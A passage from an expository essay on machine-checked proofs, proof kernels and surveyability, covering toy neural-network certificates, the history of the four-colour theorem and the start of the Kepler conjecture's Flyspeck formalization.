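# Computer-assisted proofs, surveyability and machine-checked explanations of neural networks

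## Proofs, proof checkers and certificates about neural networks

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement must hold if certain accepted assumptions hold. For most of history, a proof was also something a person could read. That changed in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem (four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match) by having a computer work through more cases than anyone could check by hand. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, as 17 million lines of code. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared it correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent programs had checked it.

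People who study neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, have a similar difficulty. The numbers inside a network determine how it responds to any input, but nobody can read them all in a large network. Some researchers therefore look for proofs about networks, or explanations of networks that a computer can check. Whether mathematics is a good model for that work depends on what a computer does and doesn't verify when it checks a proof.

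### Ordinary proofs and formal derivations

Here is an ordinary proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Call the numbers 2a and 2b. Their sum is 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is again twice a whole number.

A trained reader accepts this proof at once and, without noticing, supplies a law of algebra and the fact that a + b is a whole number. Longer proofs work the same way. The mathematician Thomas Hales explains in *Formal Proof* (2008) that mathematicians leave out routine steps and assume a great deal of context because they want the reader to follow the idea.

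A formal derivation leaves nothing out. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the definition that goes back to David Hilbert. A derivation is a list of statements that ends with the theorem. Each statement B in the list is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". Working systems allow a few more rules, such as replacing a term with an equal one.

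Hales's example is 1 + 1 = 2. S(n) denotes the number after n, so 1 is short for S(0) and 2 for S(1). Two axioms govern addition: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). The derivation then takes three lines.

1. 1 + S(0) = S(1 + 0), from the second axiom with a = 1 and b = 0.
2. 1 + 0 = 1, from the first axiom with a = 1.
3. 1 + S(0) = S(1), from line 1, replacing 1 + 0 by 1 as line 2 allows.

The last line is 1 + 1 = 2 with the abbreviations undone.

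Formalization means turning an ordinary argument into a derivation that a computer has checked. In 2008 Hales estimated that this took about a week per textbook page. AI systems now do much of the work. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the mathematicians' blog Xena, describes 13 million lines of code that Anthropic generated to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Philosophers disagree about how proofs and derivations are related. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) describes what it calls the Standard View, that anyone with enough patience could turn a correct ordinary proof into a derivation, and that a statement is a theorem exactly when its formal counterpart has a derivation. Yehuda Rav, quoted in *Evidence, Proofs, and Derivations* (2019), thought the two were different kinds of thing. For Rav, a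 proof has "an irreducible semantic content", so it means something to its readers, while a derivation is an arrangement of symbols in a formal system.

The Standard View leaves open which derivation corresponds to which proof. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, argue that a derivation must not only exist but also adequately represent the original theorem and track the steps of the original proof. A derivation can meet the first of these conditions without meeting the second. For example, a computer might derive the fact about even numbers without 2(a + b) ever appearing. This would prove the theorem but lend no support to the argument printed above.

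### What a kernel does

A proof assistant is software that people and other programs use to write and check formal derivations. The best known are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), HOL Light and Isabelle. Each has a kernel, which *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) describes as a relatively simple component that rechecks every proof generated outside it. A machine-checked proof is a derivation that a kernel has accepted.

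A kernel would check the three lines above roughly as follows. At line 1, it fetches the second axiom, substitutes 1 for a and 0 for b, and compares the result with the line, symbol by symbol. They match, so it stores the line as proved. It does the same at line 2 with the first axiom. At line 3, it confirms that lines 1 and 2 are already stored, makes the replacement, and compares again. None of these steps requires information about what a number is. If line 3 had ended in S(0), the comparison would have failed and the kernel would have rejected the derivation.

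This is also why a kernel can be small when a proof is huge. The kernel needs code for each rule, and a long proof uses the same few rules more often. HOL Light has ten rules of inference and three mathematical axioms, and according to Hales its kernel takes fewer than 500 lines of code. Other kernels are bigger. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician who works with Lean, wrote in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that, as far as he had gathered, nobody had set out to make Lean's kernel as small as possible. According to the guide *What is the kernel?*, Lean's kernel is still small enough for outside developers to write their own versions and check Lean proofs independently.

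The other half of the reason is that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Harrison (2008), in *Formal Proof—Theory and Practice*, recalls that a mechanical procedure can always decide whether a given text is a valid derivation of a given statement in first-order logic, the standard logical language, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no such procedure can always decide whether a derivation exists. The search for a proof may therefore need a person, an AI system, or large, complex and unreliable software, but none of these has to be trustworthy if a small checker goes over the result. Specialists call this arrangement the de Bruijn criterion, after N. G. de Bruijn, who in 1968 designed the first program for checking general mathematical proofs.

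Hales gives an example with large numbers:

2682440⁴ + 15365639⁴ + 18796760⁴ = 20615673⁴

A procedure inside HOL Light takes the equation as input and generates a derivation automatically, and the kernel checks each inference. At worst, a bug in the procedure would produce a derivation that the kernel rejects.

The kernel accepts a derivation of a formal statement, meaning the theorem as someone wrote it in the proof assistant's language. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement its author had in mind.

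### Surveyability

A surveyable proof is one that a human mathematician can read through and check in full. Surveyability was a central concern in Ludwig Wittgenstein's writing on mathematics. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, points out that Wittgenstein required proofs to have a form people can recognise and reproduce, so that they can tell whether they are looking at the same proof again, but did not require proofs to be short, easy or graspable at a glance. A hard argument of a hundred pages can meet this requirement.

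Proofs fail to be surveyable for different reasons, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

The most obvious reason a proof can be hard to survey is its length. Frederick Almgren's "Big Paper", on the smoothness of soap bubbles in higher dimensions, ran to 1,728 pages as a preprint. Almgren spent over a decade writing it, and Hales would have considered himself very lucky to get through it in a year. Every page is ordinary mathematics, though. Length is a matter of degree, and several readers can divide the work between them.

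A hidden computation is a different obstacle, because the steps are not on the page and the reader's skill makes no difference. The text may be quite short, but the rest of the argument depends on the answer a program gave. Appel and Haken's proof was of this sort. The term "computer-assisted proof" can cover any proof that a computer helped to produce, including some short enough to check on paper. In the narrower sense that matters for surveyability, it means a proof in which at least one necessary step is a computation too long to do by hand.

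A text can also be unreadable because of its form, even if it states every step. HOL Light has no built-in symbol for "and", so it defines "p and q" as the claim that every function gives the same result for the pair (p, q) as for the pair (true, true). A reader can work out one such line, but not a million. Hales's article cites an extreme case, in which the logician Adrian Mathias calculated that the full definition of the number 1 takes over 4 trillion symbols in the primitive symbols of the French group Bourbaki's system, even though nobody finds the number 1 hard to understand.

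A proof can be hard to survey both because it is long and because it is written in formal code. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files in the Riemann proof as Alpöge released it. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean code, which would take one reader about sixteen years at ten seconds a line and eight hours a day.

Formalization can make a proof more reliable by having a kernel check a hidden computation, but it does not make the proof surveyable. The formal proof is usually longer and written in a form that suits the kernel better than a human reader.

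### Neural networks, explanations and certificates

A neural network is a function: numbers go in and numbers come out. In between, the network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies some simple operation, and repeats this over many layers. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them, little by little, until the outputs are good. Once training ends the weights stay fixed, and the same input gives the same output. (A chatbot can answer one question in two ways because a separate step picks words at random, using probabilities that the network has computed.)

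Anyone who has the weights can carry out the arithmetic for the whole function, but the function is still not readable. Nesterov gives the example of a network that beats grandmasters at chess, and writes that no human can look at its matrices (tables of weights) and say what insight about chess it uses. A formal text with millions of lines presents a similar obstacle, because it includes every step but not the idea behind them.

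A network small enough to read shows what people are after. It has two inputs, x and y. Write pos(z) for z when z is positive and for 0 when it is not, an operation that many real networks use. The network computes three intermediate numbers:

- u = pos(x − y)
- v = pos(y)
- w = pos(−y)

Its output is u + v − w. The weights are the multipliers 1, −1 and 0 in these formulas.

A mechanistic explanation accounts for a network's behaviour in terms of what its internal parts compute. In this network, v − w always equals y, and u is the amount by which x exceeds y, or 0 if x does not exceed y. Adding u to v − w gives x when x is larger and y otherwise, so the network returns the larger of its two inputs.

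A certificate is a record that a program can use to check that a given network has a stated property. Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 2 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. There are infinitely many such pairs of inputs, so trying examples cannot prove this. A certificate could list a range for each quantity: u and v lie between 0 and 1, w is 0, and so the output lies between 0 and 2. A short program can confirm each range from the weights and the ranges before it. As with a kernel, the check does not depend on how the list was found.

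The output never exceeds 1. The list of ranges cannot show this because it allows u and v to equal 1 at the same time, which is impossible because u is 0 when y is 1. The explanation can show it, because if the output is the larger of two numbers and neither is above 1, the output is not above 1 either. A correct account of how the parts work together can support a stronger guarantee than separate bounds on each part.

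The property in a certificate is a specification, a precise statement of what a program or network should do. Harrison, writing about programs and computer chips, distinguishes the actual system from a mathematical model of it, and the specification from what people require. A proof shows only that the model meets the specification. The toy network's certificate assumes exact arithmetic, but a real computer rounds. The certificate also doesn't establish whether 2 was the right limit.

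### Whether it is true, whether anyone knows it, and why it is true

A pocket calculator gives 48,271 × 69,389 = 3,349,476,419. The equation was true before anyone pressed a key, because its truth depends only on the numbers. Most people would say that the person holding the calculator knows it is true, and that someone who guessed the same ten digits does not. The difference lies in their grounds for the belief, which for the calculator user include a good deal of experience with calculators. But that user hardly knows why the product is this number and not another. The final 9 follows from 1 × 9 = 9, but the display doesn't show how the other digits arise. Long multiplication on paper would at least show where each digit comes from.

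These questions are also distinct for proofs. Harrison observes that ordinary proofs are meant both to compel belief and to convey understanding, and that these aims can conflict because belief calls for low-level detail and understanding for high-level concepts. A kernel's check bears on whether a theorem is true and gives people who trust the kernel grounds for believing it. Enayat similarly notes that a proof can certify its conclusion without making clear why the conclusion holds.

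An explanation of a neural network can also be satisfying but false. Suppose one weight in the toy network is changed so that the network adds w instead of subtracting it. For inputs between 0 and 1, w is 0, so the output stays the same, and anyone who tested only such inputs would still report that the network returns the larger number. But given −3 and −1, it returns 1 instead of −1.

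## How the four-colour theorem was proved and received

In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed, while colouring a map of the counties of England, that four colours were enough to give neighbouring counties different colours, and he wondered whether this was true of every map. Each region has to be in one piece, and regions that meet only at a point, as Utah and New Mexico do, don't count as neighbours. Mathematicians restate the question by drawing a dot, or vertex, for each region and a line, or edge, between neighbours. The vertices must then be coloured so that no edge joins two of the same colour. Adding edges can only make this harder, so it is enough to consider triangulations, which are drawings without crossings in which every face, including the outside, has three sides.

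### Kempe's argument and its error

Let V, E and F be the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. Leonhard Euler's formula says that V − E + F = 2. Every face has three edges and every edge borders two faces, so 3F = 2E, and putting this into the formula gives 2E = 6V − 12. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that meet there. Adding up all the degrees counts each edge twice, so they come to 6V − 12, and therefore

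sum of (6 − degree) over all vertices = 6V − (6V − 12) = 12.

In any planar triangulation, the values of 6 minus each vertex's degree add up to 12. An octahedron, for instance, has six vertices of degree 4, each contributing 2. Because the total is positive, at least one vertex must have degree 5 or less.

Alfred Kempe, a barrister, based a proof on this fact in 1879. Suppose some triangulations need a fifth colour, and take one with as few vertices as possible. Remove a vertex v of degree 5 or less. The remaining graph is smaller, so four colours are enough for it. If one can always adjust that colouring to leave a colour free for v, the original triangulation needs only four colours, a contradiction. When v has three neighbours or fewer, a colour is already free.

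Now suppose v has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. The vertices that can be reached from the red neighbour along paths of alternating red and green vertices form a Kempe chain. Swapping red and green throughout the chain leaves a valid colouring, since every coloured vertex next to the chain is blue or yellow. If the green neighbour is outside the chain, the swap turns the red neighbour green and frees red for v. If it is inside, a red–green path joins the two neighbours and, together with v, forms a loop that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. No blue–yellow path can cross this loop, so a blue–yellow swap starting from the blue neighbour turns it yellow, leaves the yellow neighbour unchanged, and frees blue for v.

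Kempe made his mistake in the case of a vertex with five neighbours. Call the neighbours a, b, c, d and e, in order, and colour them red, blue, red, green and yellow. If b's blue–green chain does not contain d, or its blue–yellow chain does not contain e, swapping the two colours in that chain frees blue for the vertex. Otherwise, a blue–green path joins b to d and a blue–yellow path joins b to e. The first path separates c from e, so Kempe swapped red and yellow in c's chain, which turns c yellow. The second path separates a from d, so he swapped red and green in a's chain, which turns a green. Red then seems to be free for the vertex.

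Either swap is valid on its own. But the two paths can cross at a blue vertex, and then part of the blue–yellow path may lie on c's side of the other path. The first swap can turn yellow vertices on that part red. The blue–yellow path then no longer separates a from d, so a's red–green chain may reach d. If it does, the second swap turns a green and d red.

Percy Heawood found the flaw in Kempe's 1879 proof in 1890. He also showed that enough of the argument survives to prove that five colours always suffice (Wilson, 2016, *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*). Peter Guthrie Tait published a different proof in 1880, and Julius Petersen found a gap in it in 1891. Both proofs were surveyable, but each stood for eleven years before someone pointed out the error.

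### Unavoidable sets and reducible configurations

Nobody repaired the degree-5 case directly. Later mathematicians instead replaced the single vertex with larger patterns called configurations. A configuration is a small connected cluster of vertices with given degrees, and the vertices around it form its ring. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every triangulation that could be a smallest counterexample contains at least one of them. A configuration is reducible if any four-colouring of the rest of the triangulation extends to it, either at once or after some Kempe swaps. An unavoidable set of only reducible configurations proves the theorem, because any smallest counterexample would contain one of them and could therefore be coloured with four colours.

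The usual way to prove a set unavoidable is discharging, which Heinrich Heesch developed. Each vertex gets a charge of 6 minus its degree, which makes the total 12. Charge then moves between vertices by fixed rules that leave the total unchanged. Wilson illustrates this with a result that Paul Wernicke proved in 1904: if no vertex has degree below 5, then some vertex of degree 5 is next to a vertex of degree 5 or 6. The proof assumes the opposite, so every degree-5 vertex has five neighbours of degree 7 or more. Each degree-5 vertex starts with charge 1 and sends one-fifth to each neighbour, which leaves it with 0. Degree-6 vertices start with 0 and keep it. A degree-7 vertex starts at −1 and could become positive only if at least six of its neighbours had degree 5. Two of those six would be next to each other, which the assumption rules out. Vertices of higher degree start too low to become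 positive. No vertex therefore ends with positive charge, which contradicts the total of 12.

Wernicke's set is unavoidable, but nobody could show that its members are reducible. The smallest useful reducible configuration is the diamond that George Birkhoff studied in 1913. It has four vertices of degree 5, T, R, B and L, and every pair is adjacent except T and B. Its ring has six vertices, numbered 1 to 6. T is adjacent to ring vertices 1, 2 and 3, R to 3 and 4, B to 4, 5 and 6, and L to 6 and 1.

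Suppose the rest of the map gives the ring the colours red, green, red, blue, red, blue. R, B and L are all adjacent to one another, so they need three different colours, but each touches both red and blue, which leaves only two. Swapping colours outside the diamond solves this problem, and Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* works through the argument.

- Take the red–yellow chain from ring vertex 5. If it misses ring vertex 1, swap it. Vertex 5 turns yellow, and perhaps vertex 3 does too. Either way, T can be blue, R green, B red and L yellow.
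- If the chain does include ring vertex 1, it walls off ring vertex 6 from vertices 2 and 4. A blue–green swap from vertex 6 then turns that vertex green and leaves the rest of the ring alone. Now T and B can be yellow, R green and L blue.

That settles one of the 31 ring colourings, counting colourings that differ only in the names of the colours as the same. Sixteen extend to the diamond directly, and the other fifteen need swaps. The test has to cover all 31 because the configuration might sit in any map, and nobody knows in advance which colouring the ring will have once the rest of that map is coloured.

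Larger rings make a computer necessary. For an even number n of ring vertices there are 3ⁿ + 3 colourings with named colours. Twelve of these use only two colours and count as one pattern, and the rest fall into groups of 24 that differ only in the names of the colours. This gives 1 + 720/24 = 31 patterns for n = 6 and 1 + 4,782,960/24 = 199,291 for n = 14. A program starts with the colourings that extend without any swaps, adds those that some swap will always turn into one it already has, and repeats until it has them all or can add no more. Appel and Haken estimated that checking the output for one of their harder configurations by hand would take a person about five years of 40-hour weeks.

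If a configuration fails the program's test, one can replace it with something smaller, rather than just deleting it, before colouring the rest. Fewer ring colourings can then arise, so fewer need testing. Specialists call configurations that pass the plain test D-reducible and those that need this extra step C-reducible.

### Appel and Haken, 1976

Haken first heard of the problem as a student in Kiel in 1948, in a lecture where Heesch suggested there might be about ten thousand cases to check. In 1970 Heesch sent him the results of a discharging scheme that left about 8,900 configurations, some with rings of size 18. Haken thought that was hopeless. He and Appel later estimated that checking a thousand configurations with rings that size would have taken over 100,000 hours on a fast computer.

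An episode the following year showed how easily such work could go wrong. Yoshio Shimamoto, who ran the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, worked out that the theorem would follow if a particular configuration with a ring of 14 was D-reducible. Heesch recognised it as one he had already listed as D-reducible. Shimamoto asked for a recheck anyway. Rumours of a proof were already going round when, after 26 hours, the computer found that the configuration was not D-reducible.

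Haken then teamed up with Appel, an experienced programmer. Others were collecting reducible configurations, hoping to build an unavoidable set from them. Appel and Haken looked for the unavoidable set first, using rules of thumb to keep to configurations likely to be reducible. If a configuration took too long to test (more than 90 minutes on one of their machines, or 30 on a faster one), they dropped it and adjusted the discharging to use others. By late June 1976 they had 487 discharging rules. They had gone through about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand, and programs based on work by their student John Koch had tested some 2,000 configurations in about 1,200 hours of computer time. Appel wrote on the department's blackboard: "Modulo careful checking it appears that four colors suffice."

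Appel's daughter Laurel went through the 700 pages of detailed working and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typographical. She corrected all but fifty herself, and the rest took five days. The preprint had 1,936 configurations, including repeats and cases of one configuration inside another. Removing these left 1,482 in the version published in December 1977.

Haken took the ease of these repairs as a sign that the proof was stable, since a bad configuration could always be replaced with others. This is a reasonable answer to isolated slips, but not to a mistake in the reducibility program, which would affect every configuration it tested. The most serious error found later was in the discharging, which was done by hand. Ulrich Schmidt, a German engineering student, noticed it while checking that part of the proof for a master's thesis, and Haken needed two weeks to correct it. One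 configuration also contained a drawing error. Appel and Haken published a corrected version as a book in 1989, and Wilson reports that nobody has found a significant error.

A reader of the 1977 papers could in principle check the discharging part by hand. It consisted of 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 more pages with almost 2,500 diagrams, and about 400 pages on microfiche. According to Thomas, the most thorough attempt was by Schmidt, who checked about 40 per cent of it in the year allowed for the thesis. The reducibility part could not be checked by hand, so a reader would have had to write a program and type in 1,482 configurations.

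### Reactions

Haken presented the proof at a mathematical meeting in Toronto in August 1976. Donald Albers, who reported on the talk, had expected an ovation but heard polite applause. Mathematicians there told Albers that they were uneasy about the thousand hours of computing, and some seemed to hope that the printouts contained an error. The *New York Times* at first declined to cover the announcement because earlier proofs had all been false, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*. One head of department wouldn't let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He reasoned that no first-rate mathematician would now look for a decent proof, since the credit for being first had already been taken.

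Some experts accepted the proof quickly. William Tutte, a leading graph theorist, had written two years earlier that the method seemed very unlikely to work, but when he heard of the proof he wrote a verse in which Haken slays the Kraken. The journal's referees were also specialists with strong reason to check the proof closely. Frank Allaire, who checked the reducibility part, had been months from completing his own proof.

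Some critics questioned whether the proof could be trusted. Calude (2001), in *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time*, quotes the Fields medallist Pierre Deligne, who said that he believed a proof if he understood it, and that a computer's mistakes are harder to find. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computation made the proof a kind of experiment. Others had complaints that would have stood even if every line was correct. Paul Halmos said that mathematicians learn nothing from the proof, and Ian Stewart called the answer "a kind of monstrous coincidence". Many people found the proof ugly. Appel agreed, and said that a clean and elegant proof would be nicer.

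Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas were graph theorists who needed the theorem for other work. They trusted the computer part of the proof more than the discharging part, which had been done by hand. As far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of the discharging part. They spent a week trying to check it and gave up.

### The 1997 proof and the Coq formalization

Robertson, Sanders and colleagues decided to find their own proof. They announced it in *A new proof of the four-colour theorem* (1996), describing it as simpler than the original but still dependent on a computer, and published the full version in 1997. The proof uses 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. It follows Appel and Haken's strategy but uses the computer for unavoidability as well as reducibility.

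This made the proof easier to check. The paper is ordinary mathematics apart from two results, unavoidability and reducibility, which it attributes to computation. Thomas and his co-authors wrote out the unavoidability argument in about 13,000 lines of a formal language they devised. A person can verify any one of these lines, though Thomas admits that he and his co-authors lack the persistence to verify them all. The reducibility argument would be too long to write out, but readers can inspect the program, run it in a few hours, or write their own. Two of Thomas's students rechecked one part each, and Gašper Fijavž, a student of the mathematician Bojan Mohar, wrote independent programs that confirmed both. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reports that mathematicians accepted the new version immediately.

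Thomas conceded that people still had to trust the compiler and the hardware. He thought a machine was vastly less likely to make the same error on every run than a person was to make a mistake in the same casework. Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist then at Microsoft Research, worried more about programmers' mistakes. In *Formal Proof—The Four-Color Theorem* (2008), he points out that running the same code again cannot reveal a mistake in it. Independent programs are better evidence, but two programmers can still misread the same definition.

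In 2000 Gonthier and colleagues set out to prove part of the 1997 code correct with the proof assistant Coq. They succeeded, but still had to check that they had proved it against the right specification. The only way to do that was to formalize the entire theorem, which they finished in 2005.

Their treatment of reducibility differs from the step-by-step derivations that a simple kernel checks. Gonthier estimated that one configuration with a ring of 14 involves about 20 million cases, and 137 of the 633 configurations have rings that large. Because writing out every case as separate steps would have been impractical, the team wrote a reducibility-testing program inside Coq and proved a general theorem that any configuration for which the program returns "true" is reducible. Coq's rules treat two expressions as the same if they compute to the same value. To prove that a particular configuration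 is reducible, one cites the general theorem, and Coq runs the program to confirm that the answer is "true". Coq still has to spend time computing the 20 million cases, but they don't appear as steps in the derivation.

This turned out to be the easier part and took a few months of part-time work, while the graph theory took years. Textbook accounts rely on pictures and on facts well known in the field, and the team had to replace both with definitions that Coq could use. Gonthier writes that the effort uncovered new mathematics, including a version of the theorem that a closed curve has an inside and an outside, for maps built from finitely many pieces. It also simplified part of the unavoidability check.

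A person who trusts Coq needs to read very little of the formal proof. The first version of the formal statement rested on some 5,000 lines of definitions in combinatorics, which a sceptic would have had to understand to be sure that it expressed the four-colour theorem. So the team added a second statement about regions of the ordinary plane, which needs about 40 lines of basic topology and about 100 lines of axioms for the real numbers. In it, a map is a collection of separate regions, each open and in one piece. Two regions are adjacent if their borders share a point that is not a corner, and a corner is a point where at least three regions meet. A mathematician can compare that statement with Guthrie's question in an afternoon. Gonthier estimates in *The Four Colour Theorem* that Coq checks the remaining 99.8 per cent. The reader must therefore trust Coq, including the machinery that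 runs programs as well as the rules for single steps. Volunteers still maintain the code as a public library, rocq-community's *The Four Color Theorem*.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

The theorem guarantees that a four-colouring exists, and the main recent advance is in the speed of finding one. Appel and Haken's proof gives a method whose running time grows as the fourth power of the number of regions, n. The 1997 proof reduced this to n². Its method finds one reducible configuration, removes it, colours the rest in the same way, and puts the configuration back. Each round takes time proportional to n, and there are about n rounds.

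In March 2026, Inoue, Kawarabayashi and four colleagues posted a new proof, *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, that allows many removals at once. They show that every triangulation contains either many separate reducible configurations or many short loops that work equally well for shrinking it, and in both cases the number grows in proportion to n. Earlier proofs guaranteed only one reducible configuration, because they relied on areas where charge was left over after discharging. The new proof also finds configurations in areas where the charge is zero. Each round now shrinks the map by a constant fraction, and the total time is proportional to n log n.

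The same team removed the extra factor in October with *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs in Linear Time* (2026). The new method makes the necessary Kempe swaps without going through the whole map for each one, and its running time is proportional to n, the best possible. Carsten Thomassen, one of the team's six members, says in a press release that a map with ten times as many regions takes about ten times as long to colour, compared with about 100 times as long using the 1997 method (quoted in Nield, 2026, *A Famous 174-Year-Old Math Problem Just Got Its Fastest Possible Solution*).

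The new proof, though, is bigger than its predecessors. It uses 8,202 configurations, with rings of up to 18. One reason is that all of them are D-reducible, a restriction that had already pushed the number to 2,822 in Steinberger's *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009). The programs handle more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods by grouping them, and all the checks together take a couple of hours on a 256-core machine. Inoue and colleagues write that no person needs to look at the configurations. They expect readers to check the mathematical text and the description of each algorithm, confirm that the published C++ code matches the description, and then run it. They also asked Google's Gemini to check the proof and the code, but say that this guarantees nothing.

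The 2026 result has no machine-checked version. The team says that one would require a proof assistant with an accepted formal account of C++, and that the computation is much larger than Gonthier's. The second reason is stronger, because Gonthier's team didn't need a formal account of the programming language used for the 1997 proof. They wrote their own program in Coq and proved it correct. For now, a sceptic has about the same assurance about the 2026 result as Thomas could offer in 1998, though the four-colour theorem doesn't depend on that result.

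Nobody has produced an accepted proof short enough to read. *A Constructive Proof of the Four-Color Theorem* (Ding, 2026) offers a proof that avoids computer enumeration, but Inoue and colleagues, in a revision dated October 2026, still write that all correct proofs use computers and that incorrect ones have appeared regularly for more than a century. The existing method is also unlikely to yield a proof by hand. In the 1960s Edward Moore constructed a map that contains no reducible configuration with a ring of 11 or less. Any unavoidable set of reducible configurations must therefore include one with a ring of at least 12, and a ring of 12 already has 22,144 colourings. A readable proof would need a different idea, and Thomassen told Quanta Magazine that he will never stop thinking about finding one.

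## The Kepler conjecture and the Flyspeck formalization

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills a larger share of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Johannes Kepler published it in 1611, in a booklet on why snowflakes have six sides. The balls can shift by any amount, whereas the four-colour computations involve separate cases that a program can go through without rounding.

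Specialists call the grocer's arrangement the face-centred cubic packing, because it repeats in cubes with a ball centred at each corner and in the middle of each face. The balls touch along the diagonal of each face, so if they have radius 1, the diagonal is 4, the edge of the cube is 2√2 and its volume is 16√2. Eight cubes share each corner ball and two share each face ball, so each cube contains the equivalent of 8/8 + 6/2 = 4 balls, with a total volume of 16π/3. The density is therefore (16π/3)/(16√2) = π/(3√2), or about 0.7405. Infinitely many other packings, which stack the same flat layers with different sideways shifts, have the same density, so the conjecture is only that no packing is denser.

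### From infinitely many balls to a finite list

Each ball in a packing has a cell, made up of the points closer to its centre than to any other ball's centre. The conjecture would follow if no ball could fill more than 74.05 per cent of its cell. A similar bound holds for discs in the plane, but this one fails in space because twelve balls can surround a thirteenth so that its cell is a regular dodecahedron, and the ball then fills about 75.5 per cent of it. Regular dodecahedra can't fill space without gaps, so the packing must be looser somewhere nearby, and a proof has to show that the looser cells make up for the denser ones.

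László Fejes Tóth proposed a way to do this in 1953, by averaging over neighbouring cells, and later suggested using computers. Thomas Hales began trying other ways of cutting up space around 1989. Samuel Ferguson joined him, and they announced a proof in August 1998. Hales's summary from that time, *An overview of the Kepler conjecture*, credits Ferguson's thesis with a major step.

Their strategy was to show that any counterexample could be detected in the neighbourhood of a single ball. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) describes the version that they and others later formalized, which has the simpler local problem. It concerns the balls whose centres lie at distances between 2 and 2.52 from the centre of a fixed ball, where 2 is the distance at which balls touch. A centre at distance t scores (2.52 − t)/0.52, so a touching ball scores 1 and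 a ball at distance 2.52 scores 0. The claim is that the scores never add up to more than 12. In the face-centred cubic packing every ball touches twelve others, and the total is exactly 12. Only clusters of at most 15 neighbours need to be considered. A separate inequality about volumes connects this claim to density.

Suppose some cluster scores more than 12. Joining neighbours that are close to one another gives a graph on a sphere around the central ball. Hales worked out conditions that the graph of any counterexample must satisfy, and called graphs that satisfy them tame. There are finitely many tame graphs, and a program can list them.

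Each tame graph shows which balls are near each other but not their exact positions. The distances and angles have to satisfy many constraints, most of them nonlinear, and the aim is to show that no positions satisfy them all. Hales and colleagues illustrate the method with x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. They replace x² with y and keep only the fact that y ≥ 4. The constraints become x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 4, which contradict one another. Dropping the requirement that y = x² can only add solutions, so if the new constraints have no solution, neither do the original ones. Problems with linear constraints like these are called linear programs, and standard software solves them quickly. If a linear program does have a solution, the method splits the problem into cases and repeats the process.

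The proof also needs nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities, in up to six variables because a tetrahedron has six edges. Hales and Ferguson proved them with interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, as in the toy network's certificate. For example, suppose we want to prove that x − arctan(x) is positive for all x from 1 to 2. On that range arctan(x) lies between 0.78 and 1.11, so the difference lies between −0.11 and 1.22, which doesn't show that it is positive. The estimate is poor because it allows x to be 1 in one term and 2 in the other. If we split the range at 1.5, the difference is at least 1 − 0.983 = 0.017 on the lower half and at least 1.5 − 1.108 = 0.392 on the upper half, so two calculations prove the claim for infinitely many points. Hales and Ferguson's programs did this for boxes in six dimensions, using sharper estimates based on derivatives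 and splitting the boxes as often as necessary.

### What the referees could certify

The proof submitted to the *Annals of Mathematics* had about 300 pages of text and a great deal of code. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) counts well over 50,000 lines for Hales's share alone, in several languages. Ferguson had a separate 137,000 lines of C, much of it copied from one file to another. By comparison, the 1997 proof of the four-colour theorem needed fewer than 3,000 lines. Computers in the 1990s could barely manage the calculations, so Hales and Ferguson optimized the code heavily, often without comments. The code changed the processor's rounding rule in at least 400 places.

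The journal appointed twelve referees. Gábor Fejes Tóth, László's son, headed the panel, according to *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing* (2014). Much of the refereeing took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University. The panel reported in 2003 that it was 99 per cent confident in the proof but had been unable to check all the computer calculations. The referees had found every assertion they tested essentially correct and were strongly convinced that the approach worked, but they had only glanced at the program that listed the graphs. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, writes that they became exhausted and quit.

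The 99 per cent figure was a judgement, not a calculation. Spot checks are good evidence that a proof has few mistakes, but much weaker evidence that a search has missed nothing. A proof by elimination fails if even one real counterexample is missing from its list.

The *Annals* planned to attach a caveat to the proof but dropped it, and published a shortened version in 2005. The full proof appeared in another journal in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. The *Annals* editors also issued a policy on computer-assisted proofs, under which referees might not check the computer part line by line but would examine how the authors had guarded against errors. Hales and Ferguson had some protection against errors because they had each written a separate program for the inequalities and compared the results.

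### A gap in the text

Hales announced a formalization project in January 2003, while the paper was still in review. He called it Flyspeck, from the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". He has said that he started it out of frustration, to bypass the referees, but also because he expected formalization to become central to mathematics. The team first wrote a much more explicit version of the proof, called the blueprint. While preparing it, they found that part of the original argument was incomplete.

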